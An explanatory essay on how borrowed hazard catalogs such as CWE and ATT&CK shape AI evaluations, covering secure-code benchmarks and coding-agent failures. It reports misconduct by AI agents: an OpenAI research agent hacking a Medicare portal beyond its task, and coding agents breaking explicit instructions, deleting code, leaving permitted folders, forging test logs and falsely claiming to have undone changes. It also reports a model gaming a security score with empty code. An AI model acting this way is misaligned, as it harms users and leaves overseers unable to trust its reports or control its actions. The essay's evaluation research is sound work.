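# Borrowed hazard taxonomies in AI evaluation: what they capture and what they miss

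## What is a hazard catalog, and how does it become an AI evaluation?

A hazard catalog, or hazard taxonomy, is an organised list of kinds of error, flaw or attack. Each entry has a name and a definition, so people who find the same problem in different places can give it the same label. Programmers use catalogs of software flaws, security analysts use catalogs of attackers' methods, and hospitals use classifications of medical error. People who test AI systems often decide what to test by reusing one of these lists instead of writing their own. A list written for another purpose and reused this way is a borrowed catalog. The choice of catalog matters because catalogs can label the same incident differently or have no label for it.

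In June 2026, one of OpenAI's internal agents was researching medical spending at the company's request. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line.) The timeline in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) shows that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server through the portal's public side, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file and read it back. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached patient records. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Australia's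 prime minister described an agent that tried different techniques to get the information it wanted.

Someone labelling this with CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, would look at the portal. CWE is a public list of types of software and hardware flaws, maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE. The server ran instructions from an outsider, so the right entry is probably one for command injection or code injection, though OpenAI's short description is too vague to settle which. Either way, the label describes the Australian government's software and would be the same no matter who found the flaw.

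ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of what cyberattackers do, has an entry called Exploit Public-Facing Application, which describes the agent's action quite well. But ATT&CK explains each action by an attacker's aim, and the agent's aim was to find spending figures. A scale for medication errors gives no label, since no patient received a drug. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing "misaligned model activity", but none of the labels records that an agent overstepped an ordinary research task.

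### What the catalogs were made for

CWE is meant to help developers keep flaws out of their products. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a weakness as a condition in software, firmware, hardware or a service that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a specific, exploitable instance in a specific product. A separate public register called CVE lists vulnerabilities, and one CWE weakness can be the root cause of many CVE records. A company that knows the root cause can fix the way it writes code before the next product ships, when fixes cost less.

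CWE entries range from pillars, the most abstract, through classes and bases to variants, which usually concern one language or technology. Code injection is a base, in which the product builds code from outside input without neutralising the parts that could change what the code does. Eval injection is a variant of it, in which the program passes the input to a function that runs text as code. Two graders can correctly classify the same flaw at different levels, and their tables will then differ.

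MITRE also offers CWE in different "views", which select or arrange the same entries for different readers. One view groups weaknesses by concepts familiar to software developers, and another mainly by abstract software behaviour. A third puts every weakness into exactly one category, which makes trends easier to track, though MITRE concedes that weaknesses "defy strict categorization along only one characteristic". So the share of flaws under a given heading depends partly on the view. The April 2026 version has 944 weaknesses, and MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* lists 17 of them.

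From 2010 MITRE ran a research environment on a live part of its own network, where one team imitated known attackers and another tried to detect them. In 2013 it built the first version of the ATT&CK catalog to give both teams the same words for what attackers do. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, give the measure of success at the time as "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" The catalog's entries come largely from public reports of real intrusions, with some from offensive security research, but Strom and colleagues acknowledge that most incidents never become public.

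The catalog has two main layers. A tactic is the aim of a step, such as keeping a foothold in a network, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as scheduling a task that restarts the attacker's program. The aim can decide the label. In the 2020 revision of the design paper, an attacker who deletes files to avoid detection gets one entry and an attacker who deletes them to do damage gets another, although the deletion may look identical on the disk. The first public release, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The October 2026 release has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 tactics for business networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). (The counts are not quite comparable, because MITRE introduced sub-techniques in 2020, partly to keep the number of techniques manageable.)

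In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine concluded that medical error killed up to 98,000 patients a year in the United States, and a debate followed about what the term meant. *Tackling patient safety taxonomy*, a monograph from the American Society for Healthcare Risk Management (ASHRM), describes how the lack of common terms hampered comparison between hospitals. The World Health Organization (WHO) took up the problem internationally. *The conceptual framework for the international classification for patient safety* (WHO, 2009) set out to define and group safety concepts so that health systems could learn from incidents. WHO states that the framework "is not a classification". It is an information model, which specifies what to record about an incident and how the pieces relate, so an evaluator cannot take test categories directly from it.

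A narrower tool is the medication error index from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), last revised in 2022. It sorts errors by outcome into nine categories, from A to I. Category A covers circumstances that could cause an error, B covers an error that did not reach the patient, and I covers an error that may have contributed to or resulted in death. The index is a harm scale, meaning a graded set of definitions for how badly a patient was, or could have been, hurt. NCC MERP (2022) also counts emotional and psychological impairment as harm. The index relies on what happened to a real patient, but an AI evaluation usually has no patient, so the grader has to estimate what would have happened if someone had followed the advice.

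### From catalog to score

The conversion has four steps, and someone makes a judgement at each. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) describe one conversion in unusual detail in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They borrowed from ATT&CK and from the Cyberattack Chain, a seven-stage attack model developed by the defence company Lockheed Martin.

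First the evaluator chooses entries. Rodriguez and colleagues began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with incident data from Google's security teams, and reduced them to seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service. They chose attacks that are common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. They then used incident records and expert interviews to find the bottlenecks in each attack, the stages that take an attacker the most time or skill. They admit that these estimates are subjective. Judging which attacks are likely to benefit from AI also requires a forecast, and a wrong forecast is hard to correct. If the evaluators guess that AI will not help with some stage, they write no test for it and never see the result that would have changed their minds.

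Evaluators who borrow from medicine have many catalogs to choose from. *A review of medical error taxonomies* compared 26 taxonomies and found that only a third used theoretical concepts of error, while two-thirds classified the systemic factors behind an error. An evaluator who picks a taxonomy without systemic factors excludes them from the test, perhaps without noticing.

Next, the evaluator chooses test items. A catalog entry is a definition and a test item has to be a concrete situation, so the evaluator must decide which situations can represent the entry. Strom and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an ATT&CK technique, finding out how a computer's network connection is configured. An attacker can do that by running a small Windows program called ipconfig, or by typing a different command in PowerShell, another Windows tool. A test of the first covers only part of the technique,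 and nobody can list all the variations in advance. The evaluator must also choose how hard the items should be. Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 challenges from an outside firm, Pattern Labs, which had kept them private so that models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. Two were trivial, 8 easy, 28 medium and 12 hard.

The third step is choosing a grader: a program, a person or another AI model. Hacking challenges are fairly easy to grade. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and a program checks whether it has. However, a model that gets nine-tenths of the way normally scores the same as one that never started. For AI-written code, the evaluator can run a tool that scans for known types of flaw or try to exploit the code, and each method misses flaws the other catches. Clinical advice usually needs a reader to rate it on a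 harm scale. In medicine, ASHRM notes that independent reviewers generally agree on whether an event occurred but agree much less on the degree of harm.

Last, the evaluator combines the results. The model that Rodriguez and colleagues tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that is long out of date, solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy, 4 of the 28 medium and 1 of the 12 hard. The score is 22% if every challenge counts equally, but 43% if the evaluator averages the success rates of the four difficulty levels, because the two trivial challenges then carry a quarter of the weight. Both calculations are correct, but neither gives the chance that an attack succeeds. Rodriguez and colleagues propose a more ambitious score for how far a model cuts an attacker's costs, and their benchmark includes weights for how common each technique is in real attacks.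 The weights tie the score to real attacks, but mostly to ones carried out by people, with the costs that people face.

The catalog can also affect the count. CWE has entries for common chains of weaknesses, such as an integer overflow that leads to a buffer overflow. An evaluator who finds that chain could record the first flaw, the second, both, or the chain as a single entry.

### Why evaluators borrow

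Using a borrowed catalog still takes a lot of judgement, and some evaluators write their own lists instead. But a borrowed catalog brings a vocabulary that other people already use. If a security team learns that a model can perform a certain ATT&CK technique, the team can look it up instead of decoding a laboratory's private terms.

It also provides data for comparison. Many CVE records carry CWE labels, so an evaluator can compare the flaws in AI-written code with those people have found in released products. This comparison needs care because public records contain only flaws that someone found and reported. A human baseline on the same tasks is better where evaluators can afford one, and Rodriguez and colleagues include baselines from human experts in their benchmark.

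ATT&CK entries also link to defences that can block or detect a technique. Rodriguez and colleagues emphasise these links, and I think their reason is sound.

A defender can't work out what to buy or change from a high score on a reverse-engineering challenge, but a result tied to a particular stage of an attack at least shows where to look.

The last reason is protection against convenience. Evaluators who are free to invent their own categories will tend to invent ones that are easy to automate. With a published list that somebody else wrote, outsiders can count what an evaluation left out. The protection is only partial, since the evaluator still picks the entries, and a long catalog offers plenty of convenient ones. (Some people also use catalogs as prompts for imagining hazards that nobody has recorded yet.)

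### How a catalog can fail an evaluation

Sometimes a failure fits no entry because the catalog is missing a category. ATT&CK had a large gap of this kind until 2019, when MITRE added a tactic called Impact. Before then, ATT&CK's tactics mostly concerned stealing information and, according to Strom and colleagues, did not cover attacks meant to disrupt or destroy, such as wiping disks. An evaluator could have tested every entry in the 2018 catalog without testing whether a model would wipe a disk.

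A lossy label is correct but leaves out the most important fact about a failure. For example, "Exploit Public-Facing Application" correctly describes what the agent did to the Medicare portal, but a reader who sees only that label will picture a hacker and will not learn that the agent was doing a research task. The omission is easy to overlook because the table has no blank cell.

An untested category is a catalog entry that the evaluation does not test. Rodriguez and colleagues found that AI cyber evaluations focused heavily on exploiting vulnerabilities and often neglected reconnaissance (gathering information about a target), evasion and persistence, even though the existing frameworks included them. Adding test items can fix an untested category, whereas fixing a missing category means changing the catalog, and fixing a lossy label means recording something besides the label.

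Evaluators often report coverage, the share of a catalog's entries for which they have at least one test. Coverage reveals only which categories have no test. Even for ordinary security work, Strom and colleagues say that covering every ATT&CK technique is unrealistic and that the catalog is not a checklist.

Evaluators need to know something closer to what specialists in psychological and educational testing call content validity, which is how well the items in a test represent the whole of what the test is supposed to measure. It depends on what someone claims the test measures as well as on the items. A driving test held entirely in a car park has poor content validity as a test of driving, however carefully the examiner marks it, but it might be a good test of parking.

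CWE's Top 25 shows how representativeness differs from coverage. MITRE publishes this annual list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, ranked by their frequency and average severity in CVE records. An evaluation with a test for each covers 25 of CWE's 944 entries, or under 3%. If the items under each entry are varied enough, those 25 may represent well the claim that a model avoids the most common and severe weaknesses in recent public records, but not the broader claim that it writes secure code. Even 944 tests would not establish the broader claim, because the model could still produce a flaw that CWE has no entry for.

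Hazard catalogs are imperfect even in the fields they were designed for. Taib, McIntosh and Caponecchia (2012), in *Comparing the usability and reliability...*, compared two taxonomies for classifying medication errors. NCC MERP's taxonomy is specific to medication, while the Patient Safety Event Taxonomy, which the WHO's work built on, covers all of medicine with more than 200 categories. People applied the medication taxonomy more consistently, and Taib and colleagues report that most participants preferred it.

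A generic catalog lets AI evaluators cover more kinds of failure, but if graders apply it less consistently, their disagreements will affect the model's score. A narrow catalog may produce more consistent labels but leave out many failures. Even consistent labels can omit relevant information. For example, graders could all classify the Medicare breach the same way without recording the research task.

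## What does a catalog of software weaknesses measure in code written by AI?

Evaluators use CWE mostly to test whether AI models write secure code. It suits this purpose because each entry describes a mistake that someone can point to in a program. For example, many programs query databases in a language called SQL, and entry CWE-89 covers SQL injection. A program has this weakness if it builds an SQL command from text that a user typed, without making sure the database will treat that text as data. If a web page asks for an email address and the program pastes whatever arrives into its command, an attacker can type SQL instead and read or delete other people's records. The usual fix is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's text to the database separately.

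### From a catalog entry to a score

A CWE entry contains a definition, consequences, common examples and sometimes mitigations, according to *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026). An evaluator still has to invent a situation in which a programmer could introduce the weakness. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues did this for GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests how to continue a piece of code.

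For one SQL injection test, the researchers wrote a short Python program for a mailing list. It had a web page that accepted an email address, and a comment asking for a function that would remove the address from all subscriptions and return the number removed. They left the function blank, and Copilot suggested 25 ways to complete it. The researchers scanned each suggestion with CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding flaws in source code, which they set to look only for SQL injection. CodeQL flagged 6 of the 25, so the prompt was scored as 24% vulnerable. Copilot's top suggestion used a parameterised query and was not flagged.

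The score depends heavily on the prompt. In a longer version of the same scenario, 8 of 12 usable suggestions were vulnerable. When the researchers added another database function to the file, none of 18 suggestions was vulnerable if that function was written safely, and 17 of 18 were if it was unsafe. Each result is a correct measurement for CWE-89, so reporting a single rate for the entry requires deciding what a typical file looks like.

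### The Copilot study and its successors

Pearce and colleagues took their entries from MITRE's Top 25 list for 2021. They left out seven that they could not examine with their setup and wrote three scenarios for each of the other 18. Of the 1,084 valid programs that Copilot produced, 477 (44%) had the weakness being tested. Including their experiments on prompt wording and hardware designs, Copilot produced 1,689 programs, of which about 40% were vulnerable.

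The 40% that later papers often quote applies only to situations the researchers picked because a careless answer would be insecure. It is not the share of all Copilot's code that was unsafe. The researchers checked each program only for the weakness its scenario targeted, even though many programs had others. They also did not check whether the code did what the prompt asked.

Evaluators still pick risky situations on purpose, because ordinary programming exercises give a model few chances to write a security flaw. Many newer tests have changed the other two choices. The systems they test have also changed, from Copilot, which completed a few lines, to agents that write whole applications.

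Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, automated the method at Meta. They wrote 189 static analysis rules, which search source code for suspicious patterns without running it and cover 50 CWE entries in eight languages. CyberSecEval first uses the rules to find insecure lines in open-source code. It then prompts the tested model with either the ten lines before each insecure line or an instruction that another model writes from the passage, and checks the output with the same rules. Seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families gave insecure suggestions 30% of the time on average, and the models that were better at coding tended to give them more often.

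Those models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the detector. *SEEK* (2026) presents a method that looks up past vulnerability fixes while a model writes code, and reports that 665 of 837 CyberSecEval tasks (79%) produced no finding. The model had the method's help, so the result doesn't show how a current model does unaided.

*CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests code by running it instead of scanning it. The benchmark has 119 tasks covering 31 CWE entries in five languages, and each task asks for one function. Functional tests check that the function gives the right answers, and a security test then checks for an insecure outcome, such as hanging or reading memory it should not touch. Each task comes with two working reference solutions, one secure and one insecure, which shows that a programmer can avoid the flaw and still write a working function. On a single attempt,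 GPT-4o wrote working code 81% of the time, but code that was both working and secure only 50% of the time.

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, repeated the test on 32 models, the newest from August 2026, with 100 attempts at each task. They track the gap between the share of attempts that work and the share that both work and are secure. Among the newest flagship models, this gap ranges from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap alone can mislead because it can stay nearly the same while security improves greatly. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, working code rose from 69% to 94% and secure working code from 38% to about 66%, so the gap narrowed by only about 3 points.

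Each task in *BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) requires a working web backend, the server side of a website or app, rather than a single function. The benchmark combines 28 backend descriptions with 14 programming frameworks to get 392 tasks. After checking that a backend works, it runs exploits written by security experts against it. One task is a calculator that evaluates a sum sent by a user. A lazy solution runs the user's text as code, which lets an attacker run any command. Another attack sends a sum so enormous that evaluating it exhausts the server's resources. These attacks test for code injection and uncontrolled resource consumption, two of the 13 CWE entries that BaxBench covers. None of the 11 models in the 2025 study produced code that was both correct and secure for more than 37% of tasks, and the exploits succeeded against about half of the correct programs.

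SeCodePLT is a large set of tasks made by mutating a smaller number of seed tasks. Santos de Moura and colleagues count 44 risk categories in it and describe three possible results for each answer: it fails, it works but is insecure, or it works and is secure. However, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* that the dataset came without unit tests, the small automated checks that show whether code works, so they generated about 7.5 per task. They used the dataset to evaluate four techniques for making models write safer code, and found that the techniques often gained security by breaking the program. A large mutated set gives steadier averages, but variants of one seed task may all miss the same thing.

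*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent and hardest of these tests, LSCBench. Its 450 tasks are built from 150 real vulnerabilities, covering 24 CWE entries and seven languages. Each vulnerability has three separate tasks: filling in the missing function, writing the whole file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions describe what the software should do and never mention security. Hidden tests check whether the code works and replay an attack on it. Six leading models of mid-2026 produced working code on 74% to 91% of tasks. Claude Fable 5, the best of them on security, produced code that was both working and secure on 25%.

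GPT-5.6 Sol was evaluated in both 2026 tests. The gap between the share of its attempts that worked and the share that were also secure was 13 points on CWEval and 64 points on LSCBench, where the shares were 89% and 25%. Both benchmarks take their categories from CWE, so the catalog does not explain the difference. For LSCBench, Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects and ran the model as an agent, while each CWEval task is to write a single function from a clear description. Neither gap estimates how often the model writes insecure code in ordinary use.

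### What the labels capture well

The best argument for CWE is that a bad result leads to something a programmer can fix. In one LSCBench task, the model Kimi K3 had to rebuild a Java file that imports archives containing YAML, a format for structured text. It tested the class it wrote and fixed a bug in how the class handled corrupt archives. The class passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests because it read the YAML with a default setting that lets an uploaded file determine which objects the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe setting and passed. CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data, accurately describes the mistake, and the fix is small.

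Labels that stay the same from year to year also help evaluators notice when a new model gets worse at something. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the latest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek had regressed on uncontrolled resource consumption. Earlier models solved a text-search task with a plain search, but the newer ones treated the user's search text as a regular expression, a pattern that describes the text to match. An attacker can write a pattern that takes an extremely long time to match. An overall security score could easily rise despite this regression.

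Sometimes the results show that a software library needs fixing more than the model does. When tested for improper verification of cryptographic signatures, 73% of working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of working Python programs. The Python library refuses to decode a signed token unless the programmer names the permitted algorithm, so almost every Python answer named one. Library designers could reduce this flaw in other languages without anyone retraining a model.

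Most of these benchmarks are poor at comparing AI-written code with human code, although CWE labels should also help with that. Wu and colleagues accepted a vulnerability only if the original flawed code passed the functional tests and failed the security test. The people who wrote that code would therefore score zero, and the people who later fixed it would score 100%. Without a human baseline on the same tasks, Claude Fable 5's score of 25% doesn't show whether it is more or less careful than a human programmer.

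### Graders that see only what they look for

A static analysis rule describes one or a few ways of making a mistake in code. Peng and colleagues examined a CodeQL rule that looks for particular Python operations people use to check, insecurely, whether a web address belongs to a trusted site. The rule caught two insecure programs, but it missed two others that differed only slightly, and it flagged a secure one. The errors can be large. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on Copilot's code, in which CodeQL found the target weakness in 18% of samples and human reviewers found it in 74%.

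Bhatt and colleagues measured their detector's errors by labelling 50 answers per language by hand. Its precision was 96%, meaning that 96% of the answers it flagged were insecure. Its recall was 79%, meaning that it flagged 79% of the insecure answers. If it flags 30% of a model's answers, these figures imply that about 36% are insecure (0.30 × 0.96 ÷ 0.79). But this correction assumes that the detector is equally good at spotting every model's mistakes. A newer model that makes the same mistakes in a less familiar style would get a better score even though its code is no more secure.

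CyberSecEval also uses the same rules to choose the tasks and mark the answers, so it neither prompts for nor detects flaws that the rules don't describe. The marking is also unstable. When Peng and colleagues reran the detector on CyberSecEval's own 1,916 insecure samples, it flagged only 562, under a third, because it works poorly on incomplete code.

People sometimes disagree about what the grader should have found. Dai and colleagues report that CodeQL missed more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code. One of their examples is a program that runs a user-supplied shell script without checking it for malicious commands. But the task was to run the backup script that the user provides. Whether this is a flaw depends on who will be allowed to supply the script, which the prompt doesn't specify.

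Running an attack settles most arguments about whether a program is insecure. A successful exploit proves that it is, but a failed one shows only that the program withstood that exploit, so a security score from this kind of test is an upper limit. Vero and colleagues concede that static analysis can in principle consider every path through a program, while their exploits may miss some. They reduced the problem by refining the exploits against programs written by people and by models.

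A test that runs can still be a bad one. Wu and colleagues started from an existing collection of vulnerabilities, and their experts found that many of its tests inspected the text of the source code, so a program could sometimes pass by including the right comments. The experts rewrote the tests. To check them, they pasted the lines of the fix into the flawed program as comments and required every security test to fail that program.

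### Secure code that does nothing

If a benchmark scores only security, a model can do very well by writing less code or by avoiding the dangerous part of the task. An empty function, for example, has no SQL injection. Dai and colleagues saw this happen when they asked a model for a program that creates files with random numbers in them. The model's first version worked but was insecure. When they applied CodeGuard+, a technique that steers the model towards secure output, the model returned only the import lines and an empty function, which would pass any security test.

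Researchers used to measure functionality separately from security, on a set of ordinary programming exercises. Peng and colleagues showed that this can miss a decline in a model's ability to write working code. SafeCoder, a method of further training, had appeared to make the code written by the small model CodeLlama-7B much more secure without harming its ability to program. On CWEval, which tests each answer for both functionality and security, the share of attempts that produced working code fell from 31% to 15%, and the share that produced code that was both working and secure fell from 14% to 7%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive code altogether. It could still solve the ordinary exercises, so the separate test did not detect the decline.

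Joint scoring is clearly better, but it can penalise a good decision. *SoK* (2026), a review of secure code generation, describes an encryption task in which GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini revised its own answer to use a more modern encryption mode. The benchmark's tests used the old mode to decrypt the result, so the program failed. Developers on a real project might have welcomed the change, or they might have had years of data stored in the old format. Functional tests fix the correct answer in advance, usually by requiring the existing behaviour.

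### How much of the catalog the tests reach

The table shows how many CWE entries each test covers. All the counts for the 2025 Top 25 come from Wu and colleagues, who did not include CyberSecEval.

| Test | Source | Tasks | CWE entries | On the 2025 Top 25 | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot study (main part) | Pearce and colleagues | 54 | 18 | 13 | CodeQL and human inspection |
| CyberSecEval | Bhatt and colleagues | 1,916 | 50 | not counted | static rules |
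| CWEval | Peng and colleagues | 119 | 31 | 10 | functional and security tests |
| BaxBench | Vero and colleagues | 392 | 13 | 9 | functional tests and exploits |
| SeCodePLT | Santos de Moura and colleagues | 1,345 | 44 | 13 | functional and security tests |
| LSCBench | Wu and colleagues | 450 | 24 | 21 | functional tests and replayed attacks |

None of them covers as much as 6% of CWE's 944 weaknesses. Low coverage is partly to be expected, since the catalog includes hardware flaws and flaws specific to particular languages, which a test of Python web code wouldn't cover. Vero and colleagues also warn against reading much into the number of entries, because entries overlap and differ in severity. The figures in the Top 25 column depend on which year's list is used. The Copilot study covered 18 of the 25 weaknesses on the 2021 list but only 13 of those on the 2025 list, because MITRE had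 changed the list.

Covering many weaknesses is fairly easy if an evaluator accepts a thin test of each. *LLM-CSEC* (Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan, 2025) draws 84 prompts from MITRE's 82 entries for C and 86 for C++, which overlap heavily. One prompt is for CWE-14, in which a programmer clears a password from memory but the compiler removes the clearing step because it appears to have no effect. The prompt asks for a program that takes a password, stores it and then clears it. This tells the model to do something a careless programmer might forget, so the prompt tests whether the model knows about the compiler problem in one situation. The entry then counts as covered.

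Two benchmarks that cover the same weakness can give very different impressions of AI-written code, as server-side request forgery (CWE-918) shows. This weakness lets an attacker make a server send requests to an address the attacker chooses, perhaps inside a private network. CWEval shows its clearest improvement here, with every model family ending at a lower rate of insecure code than it started with. On LSCBench, however, the six models produced code that was both working and secure in only about 3 of 126 attempts. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a rate can fall and still be high. LSCBench also has just seven scenarios of this type.

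The largest published count of missing CWE entries comes from research on using language models to find flaws in existing code. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 227 studies in this field and analysed 12 datasets that such studies use for training and testing. The 12 datasets contain no vulnerable samples for 555 of the CWE entries that MITRE permits people to assign to vulnerabilities.

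This finding is about detecting flaws, not writing code. A detection dataset needs examples of flawed code, but a test of code generation needs only a situation in which the flaw could occur. An evaluator can invent that situation from the catalog entry, as Shahid and colleagues did. The gap matters for code generation mainly when evaluators build their tasks from recorded vulnerabilities, as Wu and colleagues did for most of theirs, because those tasks can't cover a weakness if nobody has collected an example of it.

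### Do the common weaknesses matter most?

Evaluators can defend a narrow test by saying that it covers the flaws that do the most damage, and there is good evidence for this. In the datasets of real vulnerabilities that Kaniewski and colleagues studied, the 25 most common types typically account for about 80% of all labels. MITRE ranks its Top 25 by severity as well as frequency. Evaluators with money for only 100 careful tasks should not spend most of it on very rare weaknesses. *SoK* also reports that the failures in AI-written applications cluster in familiar types such as path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) and cross-site scripting (planting code in a web page that other people view), but this evidence is weaker than it looks because a test can only find clusters among the weaknesses it tests for.

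The defence depends on models making the same mistakes as people, in roughly the same proportions, and sometimes they don't. The most common weakness in the CWEval results is log injection, in which a program writes a user's message into its log without removing line breaks, so that an attacker can forge entries. Nearly every working answer has it, across all seven model families, and HTTP response splitting, a similar mistake in the headers of web traffic, is almost as common. Neither is on MITRE's 2025 Top 25, so a benchmark limited to that list would have missed both. Defenders could fairly reply that a forged log entry is usually less serious than a stolen database.

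Evaluators also choose entries they can check, which is a bigger difficulty. Pearce and colleagues dropped seven of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses for this reason, and noted that some weaknesses cannot be judged from source code alone. Kaniewski and colleagues found the same tendency in detection datasets. These datasets contain few weaknesses that arise when correctly working parts interact badly or when a protection mechanism fails, partly because such weaknesses are rarely visible in a single function.

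Models seem to do worst on these hard-to-check weaknesses. Wu and colleagues sorted their results by what a programmer has to do to prevent the flaw. Models did best on memory safety, where the defence is a local check, such as making sure that an index is within bounds, and 34% of attempts were both working and secure. The rate was 18% for access control, which concerns who may do what, and under 1% (about 1 attempt in 144) for information exposure, which concerns what data to withhold. In the last two cases, the right answer depends on a policy that the instructions never state. Adding one sentence asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate from 25% to 46%, but results on information exposure and request forgery stayed near the bottom.

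The rarest groups have only seven or eight scenarios each, so their percentages are imprecise, although the same groups ranked highest and lowest for all six models. If the pattern holds, a test limited to common flaws that are easy to check will make models look safer than they are. Evaluators could partly correct for this by devoting more tasks to access control and information exposure, which both already have CWE entries. These tasks take more work to create, because someone has to decide who should be allowed to see what before anyone can write the test. They would still grade only the finished code, so they would miss anything harmful an agent did while writing it.

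## What goes wrong with coding agents and AI-based software that weakness labels do not record?

A coding agent edits files, runs commands, installs packages and reports on what it has done. It can do harm at any of these steps without writing insecure code. CWE describes flaws in products, so it is of little use when the harm comes from how an agent did its job. A different problem arises when a developer builds a model into a larger program, because an attacker may reach an ordinary flaw through the model. Researchers published a large study of each situation in 2026.

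### What users of coding agents report

For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 issues (public reports filed by users) from the GitHub repositories of 13 AI coding systems. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, leaving 789. Three people then read these and removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs with no wider effect, which left 547 confirmed failures. All of them involved unintended harm during ordinary use.

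The researchers drew their first list of failure types from 185 published papers rather than from CWE, and revised it as they read the incidents, ending with 33 types. An incident can have more than one type. After joint training on 100 issues, the two additional annotators labelled 69 more, in two sets, and agreed almost perfectly with the first author. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.93 on one set and 1.00 on the other. This shows that people can learn the categories, though another team might have chosen different ones.

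The table gives the most common types, along with one less common type that matters for the comparison with CWE.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share of 547 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint and instruction violation | 221 | 40.4% | changing files the user had said to leave alone |
| Destructive operation | 134 | 24.5% | deleting 3,421 lines of working code |
| Authorisation bypass | 100 | 18.3% | leaving the permitted folder to edit another project |
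| Contextual forgetting | 89 | 16.3% | relying on notes that were eight days out of date |
| Deception | 86 | 15.7% | claiming to have undone a change that was still there |
| Fabrication | 53 | 9.7% | inventing a history of code changes |
| False assurance | 50 | 9.1% | calling code with 16 serious SQL injection flaws ready for production |
| Insecure practices | 41 | 7.5% | building a database query from raw text |

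Al Hasan and Biswas use "deception" for an agent's unsupported claim to have done something, and "fabrication" for such a claim backed by forged evidence, such as a fake test log. They apply both words to what the agent produced and make no claim about what it intended.

The last row most closely matches what CWE-based benchmarks test, and 506 of the 547 incidents do not have that label. The 7.5% figure probably understates how often agents write insecure code, because users report what they notice. A developer notices a deleted folder the same day, but an injection flaw can go unnoticed for years.

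The researchers also rated severity from 1 to 5, on a scale inspired by the standard scoring system for vulnerabilities. They rated 150 incidents critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm, and 176 high, meaning severe harm that took a lot of manual work to repair. Together these 326 incidents are about 60% of the total. Users lost data in 170 incidents and money in 48. In one case of lost money, an agent set up an enterprise-grade cloud database for 35 megabytes of data without warning the developer about the price. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

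These numbers are not failure rates, because people file reports when something goes wrong and the collection has no successful sessions to compare with. Bug fixing and setup account for over 65% of the incidents, but they may also account for much of what people ask agents to do. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they cannot estimate the risk of a given task. They also write that the risk of catastrophic failure rises with an agent's autonomy, but a collection of failures alone can't show that.

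The reports come mainly from a few popular tools such as Claude Code, and most date from the second half of 2025, so newer models have since replaced the ones involved. The reports also rarely include a full log, which makes it hard to tell whether the model or the software around it was at fault. When the researchers checked 15 cases, they attributed nine to the model and six to the software. The study is good evidence that these failures happen and take recognisable forms, but weak evidence of how common they are today.

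### Looking up two incidents in CWE

Al Hasan and Biswas did not give their incidents CWE labels, so the matches suggested here are the present author's own.

In the first incident, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live system on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs programs on Cloudflare's servers. The instructions included "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system would not start. When the developer objected, the agent falsely claimed that it had restored the file and that a comparison showed no changes. It also added a storage library without checking that the library worked on Workers. The production system crashed, and the developer had to roll it back.

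The library problem is an ordinary compatibility bug. The forbidden edit is harder to classify because whether it was wrong depends on an instruction that appears nowhere in the code. If the developer had asked for the edit, it would have been at worst a mistake in a settings file. The closest traditional entry for the false report is probably CWE-451, which covers interfaces that misrepresent critical information to the user. It was written for misleading displays, so an agent's confident false statement fits it only loosely.

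An evaluator could instead treat the coding tool as the flawed product and use a newer entry, CWE-1426, which applies when a product does not adequately check a generative model's output against the intended security, content or privacy policy. The tool did let the edit through, and "don't touch existing code" is a policy if the term is read broadly. But on that reading CWE-1426 would fit nearly all of the 547 incidents, since the tool could always have checked more. The label would hide the differences between a deleted project, a false report and a surprise cloud bill, so it wouldn't help anyone decide what to fix. CWE seems to lack a category for this kind of failure.

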